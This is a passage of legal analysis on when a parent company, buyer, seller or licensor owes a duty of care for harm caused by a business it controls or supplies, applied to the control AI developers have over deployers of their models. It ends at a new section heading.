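The majority had also focused too much on control, which Lord Hamblen described as "just a starting point". Every parent controls its subsidiary in some sense, because it can usually choose the directors. The court has to ask how far the parent took over, or shared, the management of the activity that caused the harm. A parent can own all the shares in a pipeline company without helping to run the pipeline, and its engineers can run the pipeline even if the subsidiary keeps the legal power to make every decision.

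Shell's structure suggests how to reconcile this last possibility with *Renwick*, where Tomlinson held that a nominated director, Rushton, acted only for the subsidiary. Shell gave staff one kind of authority as employees of a particular company and another as members of a business division that answered to the parent. A manager using the second kind might have been acting for the parent, whereas nobody could show that Rushton had any role in the Renwick parent company.

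Lord Hamblen also held that the Court of Appeal had been wrong to use the three-stage *Caparo* test. Because the claim did not belong to a new category, the judges had no reason to ask separately whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Tomlinson had used the same test in *Renwick*, so that part of his reasoning is out of date. *Renwick* would probably be decided the same way today, because Thompson had no evidence that the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the handling of asbestos.

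### The four Vedanta routes

The claimants in *Okpabi* rewrote their legal argument after *Vedanta* and divided it into four "routes". The UK Supreme Court set them out in paragraph 26 of its judgment. According to the claimants, a duty could arise if the parent was:

1. taking over the management of the subsidiary's relevant activity, or managing it jointly with the subsidiary;
2. giving defective advice, or issuing defective group-wide safety or environmental policies, which the subsidiary implemented as a matter of course;
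3. issuing group-wide safety or environmental policies and taking active steps to ensure that the subsidiary implemented them;
4. holding itself out as exercising a particular degree of supervision and control over the subsidiary.

Lord Hamblen accepted these as "convenient headings" and warned against treating them as special tests. A claimant may rely on several at once, or on conduct that fits none of them.

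Shell's internal rules show what evidence of joint management might look like. Its "Control Framework", which applied to every company in the group, divided the organisation into business divisions that cut across the separate companies. SPDC took formal decisions about its own assets, but the relevant division generally had to approve them first. The parent's chief executive and executive committee were also responsible for the safe condition of the group's facilities. Rebecca Sedgwick, a former SPDC security manager, described the SPDC managing director's job as "effectively a puppet role". Shell disputed all this and maintained that SPDC ran its own operations.

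A claimant who relies on a defective group policy would need to identify an error in the policy itself. For example, the inspection schedule in a group manual might be too infrequent, so that a subsidiary following it misses a leaking pipe. In *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs said that group guidelines could contain "systemic errors" that harm outsiders when a subsidiary applies them. The claimants in *Okpabi* had not identified any such error in Shell's standards, so Lord Hamblen preferred not to rule on this route to liability.

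The route based on implementation can apply even when a parent wrote good rules but enforced them carelessly. Shell listed more than 170 engineering practices with mandatory safety requirements, checked compliance through audits and required its division heads to send the chief executive an annual letter confirming how far their operations complied. If more than 1,000 litres of oil spilled in a sensitive area, a member of the executive committee had to be told within 24 hours. Such a system can help prevent accidents, but it can also show that the parent knew its rules were failing.

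Vedanta's published materials illustrate holding out, the most surprising of the four routes. Lord Briggs said that a parent which claims to supervise its subsidiaries may incur a duty even if it does not do so, because its inaction may amount to "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". He did not say that the victims must have read the materials, and it would be odd to expect that of subsistence farmers. But if nobody relied on the published statements, a claimant may struggle to show that they affected what happened. Lord Hamblen left this route undecided too.

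### What remains of the Chandler indicators

In *Renwick*, Tomlinson described the *Chandler* indicators as examples of when a duty may arise, but then relied heavily on the lack of a shared business and of superior knowledge. Holly (2019), in *Zambian farmers can take Vedanta to court over water pollution*, says the claimants in *Vedanta*, *Okpabi* and *Unilever* had all built their arguments on *Chandler*. Lord Briggs thought this had restricted them unnecessarily.

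The change matters most where a parent is active but has no special expertise. Suppose a holding company has never run a chemical plant, but its executives insist on approving every repair at its subsidiary's plant and repeatedly postpone work on a leaking tank. The two companies are in different businesses, and the parent may know less about chemicals than the plant manager. This would have seriously weakened a claim by the plant's neighbours under the *Chandler* indicators, but under *Vedanta* they could argue simply that the parent had shared in managing the repairs.

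A parent's knowledge still matters. The communities in *Okpabi* alleged that the parent had long known about the spills, had expertise that SPDC lacked and knew SPDC would rely on it. These allegations closely follow the *Chandler* indicators. Even where a parent's involvement creates a duty, whether it acted carelessly will often depend on what it knew.

*Developments in parent company liability* (Sheehan, 2019) describes *Vedanta* as the culmination of a line of complex international cases. The decision simplified the law considerably in one respect. If, as Lord Briggs put it, there is "nothing special or conclusive" about the relationship between parent and subsidiary, a court can ask what the parent did about the dangerous activity without asking whether the parent resembles Cape. The same reasoning makes it harder to treat share ownership as a condition of the duty.

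### How much do the jurisdiction rulings decide?

The leading English cases did not all reach the same stage, which affects how much they prove.

| Case | Who sued | Type of decision | Result for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chandler* (2012) | An employee | Appeal after a trial | Liable |
| *Renwick* (2014) | An employee | Appeal after a trial of the duty question alone | No duty |
| *Unilever* (2018) | Plantation workers and residents | Jurisdiction ruling | No arguable duty |
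| *Vedanta* (2019) | Neighbours of a mine | Jurisdiction ruling | Arguable duty |
| *Okpabi* (2021) | Communities near pipelines | Jurisdiction ruling | Arguable duty |

*Chandler* is therefore the only one of these cases in which a court held a parent liable, and even there Cape had conceded breach. The Supreme Court has never found that Vedanta or Shell managed its subsidiary's operations. *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care for Environmental and Human Rights Impacts* (Cambridge University Press, 2019) says the *Vedanta* judges determined that a parent "can" have such a duty.

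The threshold for an arguable case is fairly low. In *Okpabi* Lord Hamblen said that a judge should normally assume that the claimants' factual allegations are true, unless they are demonstrably untrue or unsupportable. The judge should also consider whether the defendants' internal documents might strengthen the claim. The lower courts had instead conducted a "mini-trial", and Lord Hamblen criticised the parties for encouraging this by filing more than 2,000 pages of witness statements.

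The way Shell's documents emerged supports his caution. A former SPDC employee gave the claimants the Control Framework when the case was already in the Court of Appeal. Shell produced a second important document, on health, safety and the environment, only after a court order and on the last day of the hearing. Without an appeal, the claim would have ended before any judge saw either document. In related proceedings, a Dutch court had also ordered Shell to produce audits and compliance letters to show how its supervision worked. The evidence of a parent's involvement in a subsidiary is mostly in documents that outsiders do not have, so a test that required claimants to prove that involvement at the start would defeat many good claims. It would also end some bad claims early, whereas under a low threshold a parent may have to spend years and a great deal of money defending a claim that eventually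 fails.

A trial judge in *Okpabi* would still have to decide whether Shell's managers used the powers the documents gave them. The claimants would then have to prove that the parent was careless and that this caused their losses, which could be difficult where thieves had damaged the pipelines. The Supreme Court also left open whether the case would stay in England, because the High Court had not yet considered Shell's other objections to jurisdiction.

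The statements of law in these rulings carry more weight than the results, because the Supreme Court was explaining what a claimant must eventually prove, and lower courts will treat that explanation as authoritative. There are still some reasons for caution. Lord Hamblen decided *Okpabi* on the mini-trial error and found it unnecessary to determine whether the other errors, including the emphasis on control, had affected the result. In *Vedanta*, Zambian law governed how much intervention would make the parent liable, and in *Okpabi* the parties agreed to treat Nigerian and English law as materially the same.

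*Vedanta* ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether sustainability reports and group policies had created a duty on the facts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* records that Vedanta and KCM settled with more than 2,500 villagers, 643 of them children.

Courts in New Zealand and Canada have allowed similar claims to proceed, also without deciding liability. In *James Hardie Industries plc v White* (2018), the New Zealand Court of Appeal let building owners pursue the foreign parent of a local company over allegedly defective cladding. Because the claim concerned a product, it extends the argument for a parent's duty beyond workers and neighbours. In *Choc v Hudbay Minerals Inc* (2013), an Ontario court refused to strike out claims by Indigenous Guatemalans who blamed a mining subsidiary's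 security personnel for shootings and rapes. The claimants alleged that the Canadian parent was itself negligent in managing security. The Ontario judge treated the proposed duty as potentially new, whereas the UK Supreme Court later held that ordinary principles already covered claims against parents.

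## Can a company owe such a duty for a business it does not own?

Suppose the building group sells its shares in the scaffolding company to the foreman. The group's engineers still write the scaffolders' instructions, choose their clamps and visit the site, but now under a services contract. One of those clamps fails and a pole hits the passer-by. If the engineers' work was enough to give the group a duty to her before the sale, it is hard to see why selling the shares should have ended it.

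*Vedanta* and *Okpabi* support the view that a company can owe such a duty for a business it does not own, though neither case decided the point. Ownership alone is not enough, as A&O Shearman's *Disputes 101* (2026) confirms, because the duty depends on how a company uses its opportunity to intervene. Ownership does not seem strictly necessary either, because a contract can provide the same opportunity. In *Dorset Yacht*, the Home Office could owe a duty for damage done by young offenders because it had control over them, and in *Connelly* Mr Justice Wright compared the parent to an outside safety consultant.

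A claim against a contract partner is still harder to win. A majority shareholder can usually replace a company's directors, so the company's managers tend to do what the shareholder suggests. A licensor has only the powers in its contract. The strongest of these may be to end the agreement, and the licensee might then carry on under another name. The licensee also has its own owners and often its own experts, so a court will be slower to infer that it relied on the licensor for safety in the way that Cape Products was thought likely to rely on Cape.

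The contract may make the licensee responsible for safety. The passer-by never signed it, so it cannot by itself cancel a duty that the licensor owes her, but it is evidence of who had taken on the task. Judges are also wary of making a large company answerable for all its suppliers, customers and licensees, since there may be thousands of them.

### A half-owned dam

On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil collapsed, releasing more than 40 million cubic metres of liquefied mining waste. The flood killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and followed the Doce river for over 600 kilometres to the Atlantic. The dam was owned and operated by Samarco, a joint venture owned equally by the Brazilian mining company Vale and a BHP subsidiary. More than 600,000 claimants sued BHP's English and Australian parent companies in London.

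In *Município De Mariana v BHP Group (UK) Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice O'Farrell held BHP liable after a full trial in the High Court. She applied Brazilian law, so the decision is not a precedent on the English duty of care. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and she heard days of evidence on it from Brazilian law professors.

She found BHP liable on two grounds. The first was a Brazilian environmental statute that holds polluters liable regardless of fault and counts anyone indirectly responsible for the polluting activity as a polluter. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* lists financing the activity and profiting from it among the factors that Brazilian courts consider. English negligence law has no such rule, so a bank does not owe a duty to a mine's neighbours just because it lends the mine money.

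The second ground, fault under the Brazilian Civil Code, is closer to English law. O'Farrell found that BHP had assumed responsibility for assessing and managing the dam's risks, and therefore had a duty to avoid harm. Part of the dam slipped in August 2014, but Samarco kept raising it. BHP's engineering expert accepted that the slip should have prompted an analysis of the dam's stability, and that it was imprudent to keep raising the dam without one.

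BHP argued that it had only behaved as a large shareholder does, and that Samarco planned and ran its own projects. But the judge, O'Farrell, found that BHP and Vale had controlled and operated Samarco in practice. BHP had representatives on all of Samarco's committees, and she found its staff involved "at every level", from strategy and dividends to detailed operations. Ashurst's *Parent Company Liability post-Vedanta* mentions spreadsheets in which BHP set Samarco deadlines on matters such as production, projects and risk. O'Farrell rejected a third claim, that BHP had abused its power as a controlling shareholder, because the Brazilian company-law duties in question did not protect outsiders.

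In *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Fraser, in the Court of Appeal, refused BHP permission to appeal against the findings on liability and described its selective use of documents as "island-hopping". A second trial, on the amount of damages and other outstanding issues, is due to start in the second half of 2027 and run into 2028.

Linklaters see a parallel between O'Farrell's approach and the English question of how far a parent intervened in its subsidiary's operations. If English judges follow her approach, a company could owe a duty without holding a majority of the shares, and two companies could share control of a third. That would not establish that a company with no shares could owe a duty. BHP had votes and board seats at Samarco, and a licensor or customer normally has neither.

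### Workers in a supplier's factory

In *Limbu & others v Dyson* (Court of Appeal, 2024), 24 migrants from Nepal and Bangladesh sued Dyson, the British maker of vacuum cleaners, although they had worked for two Malaysian manufacturers that supplied Dyson but that it did not own. They alleged that traffickers had brought them to Malaysia, where they endured forced labour and, in some cases, detention and beatings.

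Mishcon de Reya's *Responsibility without liability* (2026) sets out the workers' argument that Dyson owed them a duty. They alleged that Dyson exercised significant control over the factories, imposed standards on them and monitored compliance, and knew or should have known of the high risk of forced labour. These allegations closely resemble a claim against a parent company, except that the alleged control came from purchasing power rather than shares. The workers also claimed that Dyson had unjustly enriched itself through lower production costs.

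No court tested those allegations. The appeal concerned whether the case should be heard in England or Malaysia, and the Court of Appeal chose England. The UK Supreme Court refused Dyson permission to appeal in May 2025, and the High Court set a trial for April 2027. In January 2026, the High Court confirmed that Dyson could face more than a hundred further claims. The parties settled the following month. According to their joint statement in Leigh Day's *Dhan Kumar Limbu and others v Dyson Technology Limited* (2026), Dyson has always denied liability and admits none.

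Mishcon de Reya describe the settlement as an acceptance of responsibility. That is a generous reading of a statement that attributes the settlement to the cost of litigation and the benefits of settling. Tobacco farmers in Malawi brought a similar claim in *Josiya v British American Tobacco* (2021). Herrington Carmichael's *The Parent Trap* reports that the High Court refused to strike it out, which again left liability undecided.

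The workers lost the main case in which judges did rule on a buyer's duty. Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed 1,130 people. Many of them had been sewing clothes for Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer. They worked for New Wave, which occupied two floors that the building's owner had added illegally. Survivors and relatives brought a $2 billion class action in Ontario.

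Loblaw's code of conduct required its suppliers to obey the law and keep a safe workplace, and Loblaw paid an inspection company, Bureau Veritas, to check. According to Doorey's *Lost in Translation* (2025), the inspectors reported 30 breaches of the code at New Wave in 2011 and 2012, and Loblaw followed up none of them. But Loblaw had ordered only a basic audit, which did not cover whether the building was structurally sound.

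The trial judge dismissed the claim in 2017 without a trial because he thought it plain and obvious that it would fail. Siskinds, a Canadian law firm, reports that he saw some policy reasons for a duty, such as holding companies to their claims of good citizenship, but was more concerned about a "massive extension of liability" for businesses with foreign suppliers. He also ordered the claimants to pay more than $2.3 million of the defendants' legal costs, which would deter most people from trying again.

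In *Das v. George Weston Limited* (2018), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the dismissal. It held that the law of Bangladesh applied, that most of the claims were out of time and that the rest were bound to fail (Conflict of Laws, *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*). The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal.

Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* summarises why the Ontario judges thought the English cases were different. Loblaw had little control over the factories, was not in the same business, had no superior knowledge of structural safety and had never undertaken to inspect the structure. The points about shared business and superior knowledge follow the *Chandler* indicators, and they count for less since *Vedanta*, which the UK Supreme Court decided four months after the Ontario decision. The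 lack of control and of any undertaking to inspect would still be serious obstacles in England.

Doorey finds the ruling on control hard to reconcile with Loblaw's publicity, because a company that publishes a code for its suppliers implies that it can influence them, mainly by placing or cancelling orders. Doorey asks what the code was for if Loblaw had no such influence. This is a fair criticism of the company, but influence over a supplier is not the same as control of its factory. Loblaw could have paid for a structural survey or taken its orders elsewhere, but it could not have kept the workers out on the morning of the collapse, when New Wave's managers ordered them back into a building that the public had been warned was unsafe.

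### A ship sold for scrap

A company may also put people at risk by choosing whom to sell to. Mohammed Khalil Mollah had worked for about nine years in the shipyards of Chattogram, Bangladesh, where men take ships apart by hand on tidal mudflats without cranes, scaffolding or harnesses. In March 2018 he fell to his death from an oil tanker. His widow, Hamida Begum, sued Maran (UK) Ltd, an English company in the shipping group that had owned the tanker.

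Maran did not own or run the yard, and had not sold the ship to it. It had arranged a sale to a cash buyer, a middleman that buys old ships for demolition. In *Hamida Begum (on behalf of MD Khalil Mollah) v Maran (UK) Ltd* (2021), Lord Justice Coulson, in the Court of Appeal, described the evidence that Maran knew where the tanker would end up. The price, over $16 million, was at the high end of the likely range, and there was little fuel left in the tanks, both of which pointed to Bangladesh. China was the only realistic place to dismantle so large a tanker safely, but it cost more. Maran accepted that the court should assume, for the purposes of the hearing, that it had known.

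Begum's lawyers argued for the duty in two ways. They first relied on *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which established a manufacturer's duty to the consumers of its products, and treated the tanker as a dangerous product. Coulson doubted that this argument would succeed at trial. DLA Piper's *Court of Appeal agrees it is arguable that a duty of care* (2021) explains that it depended heavily on foreseeability, which is not enough on its own. The earlier cases also required considerable supervision and control over the third party, and Maran seemed to have had little of either over the yard.

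The other argument was that Maran had created the danger. English law makes an exception to the general rule about third parties when the defendant creates a danger that somebody else then sets off. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), for example, a carter left his horses unattended in a busy street, and they bolted when a boy threw a stone. The carter's employer had to compensate a policeman who was hurt while stopping them. Coulson thought that applying this exception to the sale of a ship would be unusual, but not an entirely new basis of liability. All three judges held that the claim was arguable.

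Maran pointed to a clause in the sale contract that required the buyer to confirm it would sell only to a yard with good health and safety practices. But Begum had credible evidence that both parties knew the buyer would ignore it. Coulson said that Maran could have given the clause "teeth", for instance by making payment depend on proof that the ship had gone to a suitable yard. A licensor that forbids dangerous uses of its product, and knows that a licensee ignores the ban, could face the same objection.

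*Begum* is the most helpful English case for someone injured by a licensee, because Maran's control ended with the sale and the court still thought a duty arguable. But it is a weak precedent, because the judges were deciding only whether to let the claim continue, and Coulson placed the claim at the edge of the law's development. The facts were also extreme. Maran allegedly knew that the ship was going to a place where deaths were common, whereas most licensors know only that some of their licensees may be careless.

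The claim may never have reached a trial on these points. Bangladeshi law allowed one year to sue, and Begum had started her claim less than two weeks late. The Court of Appeal sent the case back for a judge to decide first whether that limit would cause her undue hardship. CMS's *The law of tort does not stand still* suggested that the case might fail on that question, because she had known within the year that she could sue. No ruling on Maran's liability appears to have followed.

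### Franchisors and brand owners

A franchisor has a more continuous relationship with its franchisee than Maran had with the yard. It licenses a name and a way of doing business, usually in return for fees. The franchisee owns the shop and employs the staff, but the franchisor may set details such as the menu and uniforms, and send inspectors to check compliance. AI licence terms can also restrict what a deployer does, though often in much less detail.

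The California Supreme Court considered such an arrangement in *Patterson v Domino's Pizza* (2014). Taylor Patterson, a teenager who worked at a franchised pizza shop, alleged that her assistant manager had sexually harassed and assaulted her. She sued both the franchisee and Domino's, the franchisor. Domino's had a long manual on how to run a shop, and she argued that this control made it liable for the assistant manager's alleged conduct.

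The court ruled for Domino's by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that a franchisor needs uniform standards to protect its brand, and that imposing them does not make it responsible for everything that happens in the shop. It would be liable only if it had kept or assumed a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and the staff's day-to-day behaviour at work. The franchisee handled these matters itself. The dissenting judges thought a jury should decide, partly because of evidence that a Domino's representative had told the franchisee to get rid of the manager.

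Lawyers sometimes shorten this to a test of actual control over the harmful activity, although the majority's wording also covers a right of control that the franchisor retains. Control over one part of a business does not count as control over another. Domino's rules on pizza toppings had nothing to do with harassment. If a franchisor set the delivery times and a driver hit a cyclist while rushing to meet them, the franchisor's control would be much more closely connected to the harm.

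*Patterson* concerned vicarious liability, and English law has no special version of that doctrine for franchises. A claimant must generally show that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or in a similar position. In *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank was not vicariously liable for a doctor who allegedly assaulted job applicants during medical examinations, because he was in business on his own account. Most franchisees are also in business on their own account. A company can also be liable as an accessory to another's wrong, but A&O Shearman note that this requires a common design and knowledge of the essential facts. A licensor that was merely careless would therefore not be liable as an accessory.

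The nearest English equivalent is the question in *Okpabi* of how far the defendant took over or shared the management of the relevant activity. It too concerns the activity that caused the harm rather than general influence, but the claimant must also prove that the franchisor itself was careless. She may not need to prove control, however, if the franchisor gave bad advice. A franchisor that instructs staff in its manual to clean a fryer in a dangerous way could owe a duty to people burned as a result, even if it never hires, supervises or dismisses anyone. There appears to be no English appellate decision on a franchisor's duty in such a case.

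Brand licensors are usually less likely to owe a duty. A fashion house that lets another company put its name on a hairdryer will want to approve the design and may test samples, but often only to protect the brand's reputation. In the United States, a trade mark owner that does not control the quality of its licensees' goods can lose the mark. An English judge would probably ask whether the licensor checked the hairdryer's wiring or only its colour, because brand controls, like the ordinary dealings between parent and subsidiary in *Chandler*, are weak evidence of a duty unless they concern the danger. Product liability statutes may separately make a business liable for defective goods that carry its name.

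### Which facts bring a licensor nearer to a duty?

No court has ranked the facts that matter, so the following order, from strongest to weakest, is an inference from the cases above and those on parent companies. It assumes that each fact concerns the activity that caused the harm. A claimant with several of these facts has a much better case than a claimant with only one.

1. The licensor requires the method that causes the harm. If the licensee follows a dangerous instruction, the claimant can say that the licensor's own act injured her, and she may not need an exception to the rule about third parties. Cape had designed the process that filled the yard at Uxbridge with dust. An optional guide that the licensee often ignores is much weaker evidence.

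2. The licensor has special knowledge of the danger. This matters most if the licensee lacks that knowledge and the licensor can see that it does. Knowledge alone does not create a duty, but in *Begum* it turned the sale of an old ship into an arguable case of creating a danger.

3. The licensor can stop the activity. A power to halt a particular operation at once is better evidence than a right to end the contract at the end of the year. It is better still if the licensor has used the power before, since the licensee may then reasonably expect it to step in again. A buyer's freedom to take its orders elsewhere, which Loblaw had, is near the bottom of this range.

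4. The licensor inspects. What the inspections cover is crucial, because the judges in *Das* would not extend a basic audit into a promise to check the building. A licensor that regularly inspects for the danger in question and orders repairs is partly managing safety. One that has reserved a right to inspect and never used it has done very little.

5. The licensor publicly claims to supervise its licensees. This is the holding-out route from *Vedanta*, which remains undecided even for parents. Loblaw's published code did not help the Rana Plaza workers. A specific statement that the licensor checks every licensee's safety system would be more useful to a claimant than a general commitment to high standards.

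## How much control do AI developers have over the businesses that deploy their models?

A developer's power over a deployer depends largely on whose computers run the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change it or switch it off at any time, but it can do neither to a copy the deployer has downloaded. How much the developer knows about the deployer's product often depends instead on whether its engineers helped to build it.

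### Inside the developer's own group

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a group of companies. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes how a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is an American for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. When the group took this form in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group's shares, slightly less than Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 per cent. The Foundation's control comes instead from special voting rights that only it holds, which let it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and replace them at any time.

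The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee also oversees safety and security practices across the whole organisation. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the restructuring, found that the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model. These powers are much more specific than the power to choose directors. A claimant would still need internal documents to learn how often the committee used them and whether it looked at individual products.

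Under the 2025 arrangements, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter attended as a non-voting observer. After *Renwick*, a claimant has to show which company a director was acting for, and that is harder when the same people run both.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against five OpenAI companies alleges that OpenAI OpCo develops and sells ChatGPT, that OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent, and that OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property. It also alleges that the Foundation publishes the specifications that govern how the group's models are developed and deployed. The state has an interest in giving each defendant a part in the events. If its allegations are right, different companies in the group own the technology, sell it and write the rules for it.

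Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no corporate parent of this kind. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, says that a Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial stake. A company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Someone injured by one of Anthropic's own products could sue Anthropic itself and would have little reason to sue a company above it.

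### Engineers at the client's desk

In May 2026 both developers announced ventures that install their models at other businesses. OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, and with more than $4 billion of initial investment. OpenAI is the majority owner and controls the company.

The new company sends "forward deployed engineers" to work inside a client's organisation. They look for tasks where AI would be useful and, with the client's managers, choose a few. They then design, build, test and deploy a system, connecting OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. If the company selling the medicines app had hired them, OpenAI's subsidiary might have designed the check meant to catch a dangerous dose.

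OpenAI calls the Deployment Company a "standalone business unit" and also "an extension of OpenAI". In a lawsuit, the defence would probably quote the first phrase and the claimant the second. Zhao (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report for a Chinese news site, adds that some of OpenAI's own engineers will join the company on secondment. The Deployment Company's chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's team of more than a hundred such engineers. The company also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. It then agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*.

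Zhao gives the example of BBVA, a Spanish bank that had spent months building a tool to analyse credit risk. An OpenAI engineer proposed a different design, in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60 per cent to 80 per cent. The figures come from BBVA, which is a founding partner of the Deployment Company. Even so, the example shows how closely a developer can be involved in a deployer's product, and an engineer who designs the checks is likely to learn a lot about the mistakes they miss.

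Anthropic's venture has a similar purpose but a different ownership structure. Anthropic announced it with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs in *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). The venture is aimed at mid-sized businesses, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build AI systems. In one of Anthropic's examples, engineers work with clinicians at a group of medical practices to build tools for notes, medical coding and prior authorisation requests.

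The venture began trading in July 2026 as Ode with Anthropic. Hellman & Friedman (2026) describe it as a standalone company built around Anthropic engineers and the staff of Fractional AI, a firm acquired in May. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it is part of a $1.5 billion joint venture to which Anthropic and the two other lead partners each committed about $300 million. Those sums suggest that Anthropic does not own a majority, although voting power need not be proportional to investment, and the OpenAI Foundation's is not. Anthropic may have more influence by supplying the engineers and the model than by holding shares.

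A developer can also train another company's consultants. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) describes an agreement under which OpenAI-trained engineers work within IBM's consulting business. OpenAI does not own IBM and has much less power to direct its staff than an owner would, but its training could still affect many clients' systems, since the engineers might repeat a mistake in it wherever they work.

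### Customers who connect through an API

Most businesses that deploy AI models do not have one of the developer's engineers on site. OpenAI says more than a million businesses have adopted its products and APIs, far too many for it to know each one well.

Suppose a customer types a question about her tablets into the medicines app, which uses a model through the developer's API. The app adds its own standing instructions, and perhaps her prescription, and sends everything to the developer's servers. The model writes an answer there, which is sent back to the app. The app may check or shorten the answer before showing it to her. The developer handles only the middle of this process, but that gives it a lot of power.

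Before the app goes on sale, the developer can set rules for its use. It might forbid advice on doses unless a pharmacist reviews it, and require the app company to impose similar rules on its own customers. It can also require its approval for sensitive uses. But approval takes staff and time, so a developer with very many customers will usually have to trust most of them to follow the rules.

Once people are using the app, the developer can automatically screen questions and answers and block any that its software classifies as dangerous. It can keep logs and have staff review them, unless it has agreed to delete the customer's traffic. The standing instructions pass through its servers too, so it can often work out what the app is for.

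The developer can also update the model, which may change the app's answers without the app company doing anything. An update can remove a danger, but it can also introduce one, since an app that worked well with the old version may not work well with the new one. A&O Shearman report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a company may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks of harm. Finally, the developer can withdraw the model from everyone or cut off one customer.

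The US government has argued that Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models is a security risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. The case was not about tort, and the judges did not consider whether that ability gave Anthropic a duty to people harmed by a deployer.

Despite this power, the developer may know little about what happens to the app's customers. It does not see the app's screens or know whether anyone reads the warnings. It may not know whether a pharmacist really reviews the answers, and it will seldom learn that a customer has gone to hospital. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller can look the same whether a nurse or a confused patient asks it. The right dose for an adult could be dangerous for a child, and the developer cannot tell whether the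 patient is a child unless the app or the user includes the age.

Some risks are hard for anyone to foresee. Reed and colleagues note that companies in the supply chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They add that a risk can arise from interactions between different companies' technologies and may not appear until the finished system is in use. For example, the app might shorten a good answer and cut off the sentence about kidney disease. The customer would see only the first half of the answer, but the developer would find all of it in its logs.

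### Models on somebody else's computers

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to models that other companies developed. In some arrangements, the cloud company handles the sale but the developer still runs the model, so the developer keeps most of the powers it has over a direct customer.

In other arrangements, the cloud company runs the model on its own servers and keeps the traffic data. The developer can still choose which versions to supply and write usage rules into the resale contract, but it may need the cloud company's help to investigate a complaint or cut off a deployer, and it may not know the deployer's name. A cloud company might also sell access to a software firm, which sells a product to a clinic, which uses it to advise a patient. Each contract in that chain then has to pass on the developer's rules.

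A developer gives up the most control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned in training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The licence may forbid dangerous uses, and the developer could sue a business if it discovers a breach. But it cannot filter the answers, read the traffic or switch off the copies on somebody else's machine. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it.

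*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deployer can fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) without knowing how the developer built it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. No one can cleanly separate the original model from the later changes, so it may take long and expensive litigation to find out whose work caused the harm.

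Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers should not escape responsibility, partly because they "retain the ability to control the systems they release". That is largely true of models offered through an API, but too broad for models that anyone can download. A developer that publishes weights makes its main safety decisions before release, when it chooses what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. In this respect it is like Maran after the sale of the oil tanker. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has similarly suggested that how a system is released can help policymakers decide who should deal with its risks.

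Some licensees get a private copy of a model under a negotiated contract. The developer knows who these licensees are and can require them to report accidents and install updates, but it has to rely on them to comply.

### Power and knowledge compared

The table below shows the usual position for each arrangement, but a contract can change it considerably. For example, a contract might let a developer inspect a licensee's records or stop a developer from keeping an API customer's traffic.

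| Arrangement | Developer's power to intervene | Developer's likely knowledge of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary within the developer's group | Very strong: the group can set policy, change the product or stop selling it | Good, from its own traffic, staff and complaints |
| Majority-owned installer, such as the OpenAI Deployment Company | Strong: it controls the installer and supplies the model | Good while engineers are building the system; weaker after they leave |
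| Joint venture, such as Ode | Substantial, through engineers, the model and whatever votes it holds | Good for projects its engineers work on |
| Direct API customer | Strong over the model: it can filter, update or cut off access | Partial: it can see requests and answers, but rarely the consequences |
| Cloud resale, with the reseller running the model | Moderate: it may need the reseller to act | Poor if the reseller keeps the traffic |
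| Downloadable weights | Strong before release, very weak afterwards | Poor: it depends mostly on reports from others |

A developer could stop an API customer's dangerous use of its model within minutes, but may not find out about it for months. Joint ventures can present the opposite problem. An Anthropic engineer working on an Ode project might see a fault in a clinic's system but lack the authority to make the clinic stop using it, though Anthropic could still cut off the model.

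### The teddy bear that talked about matches

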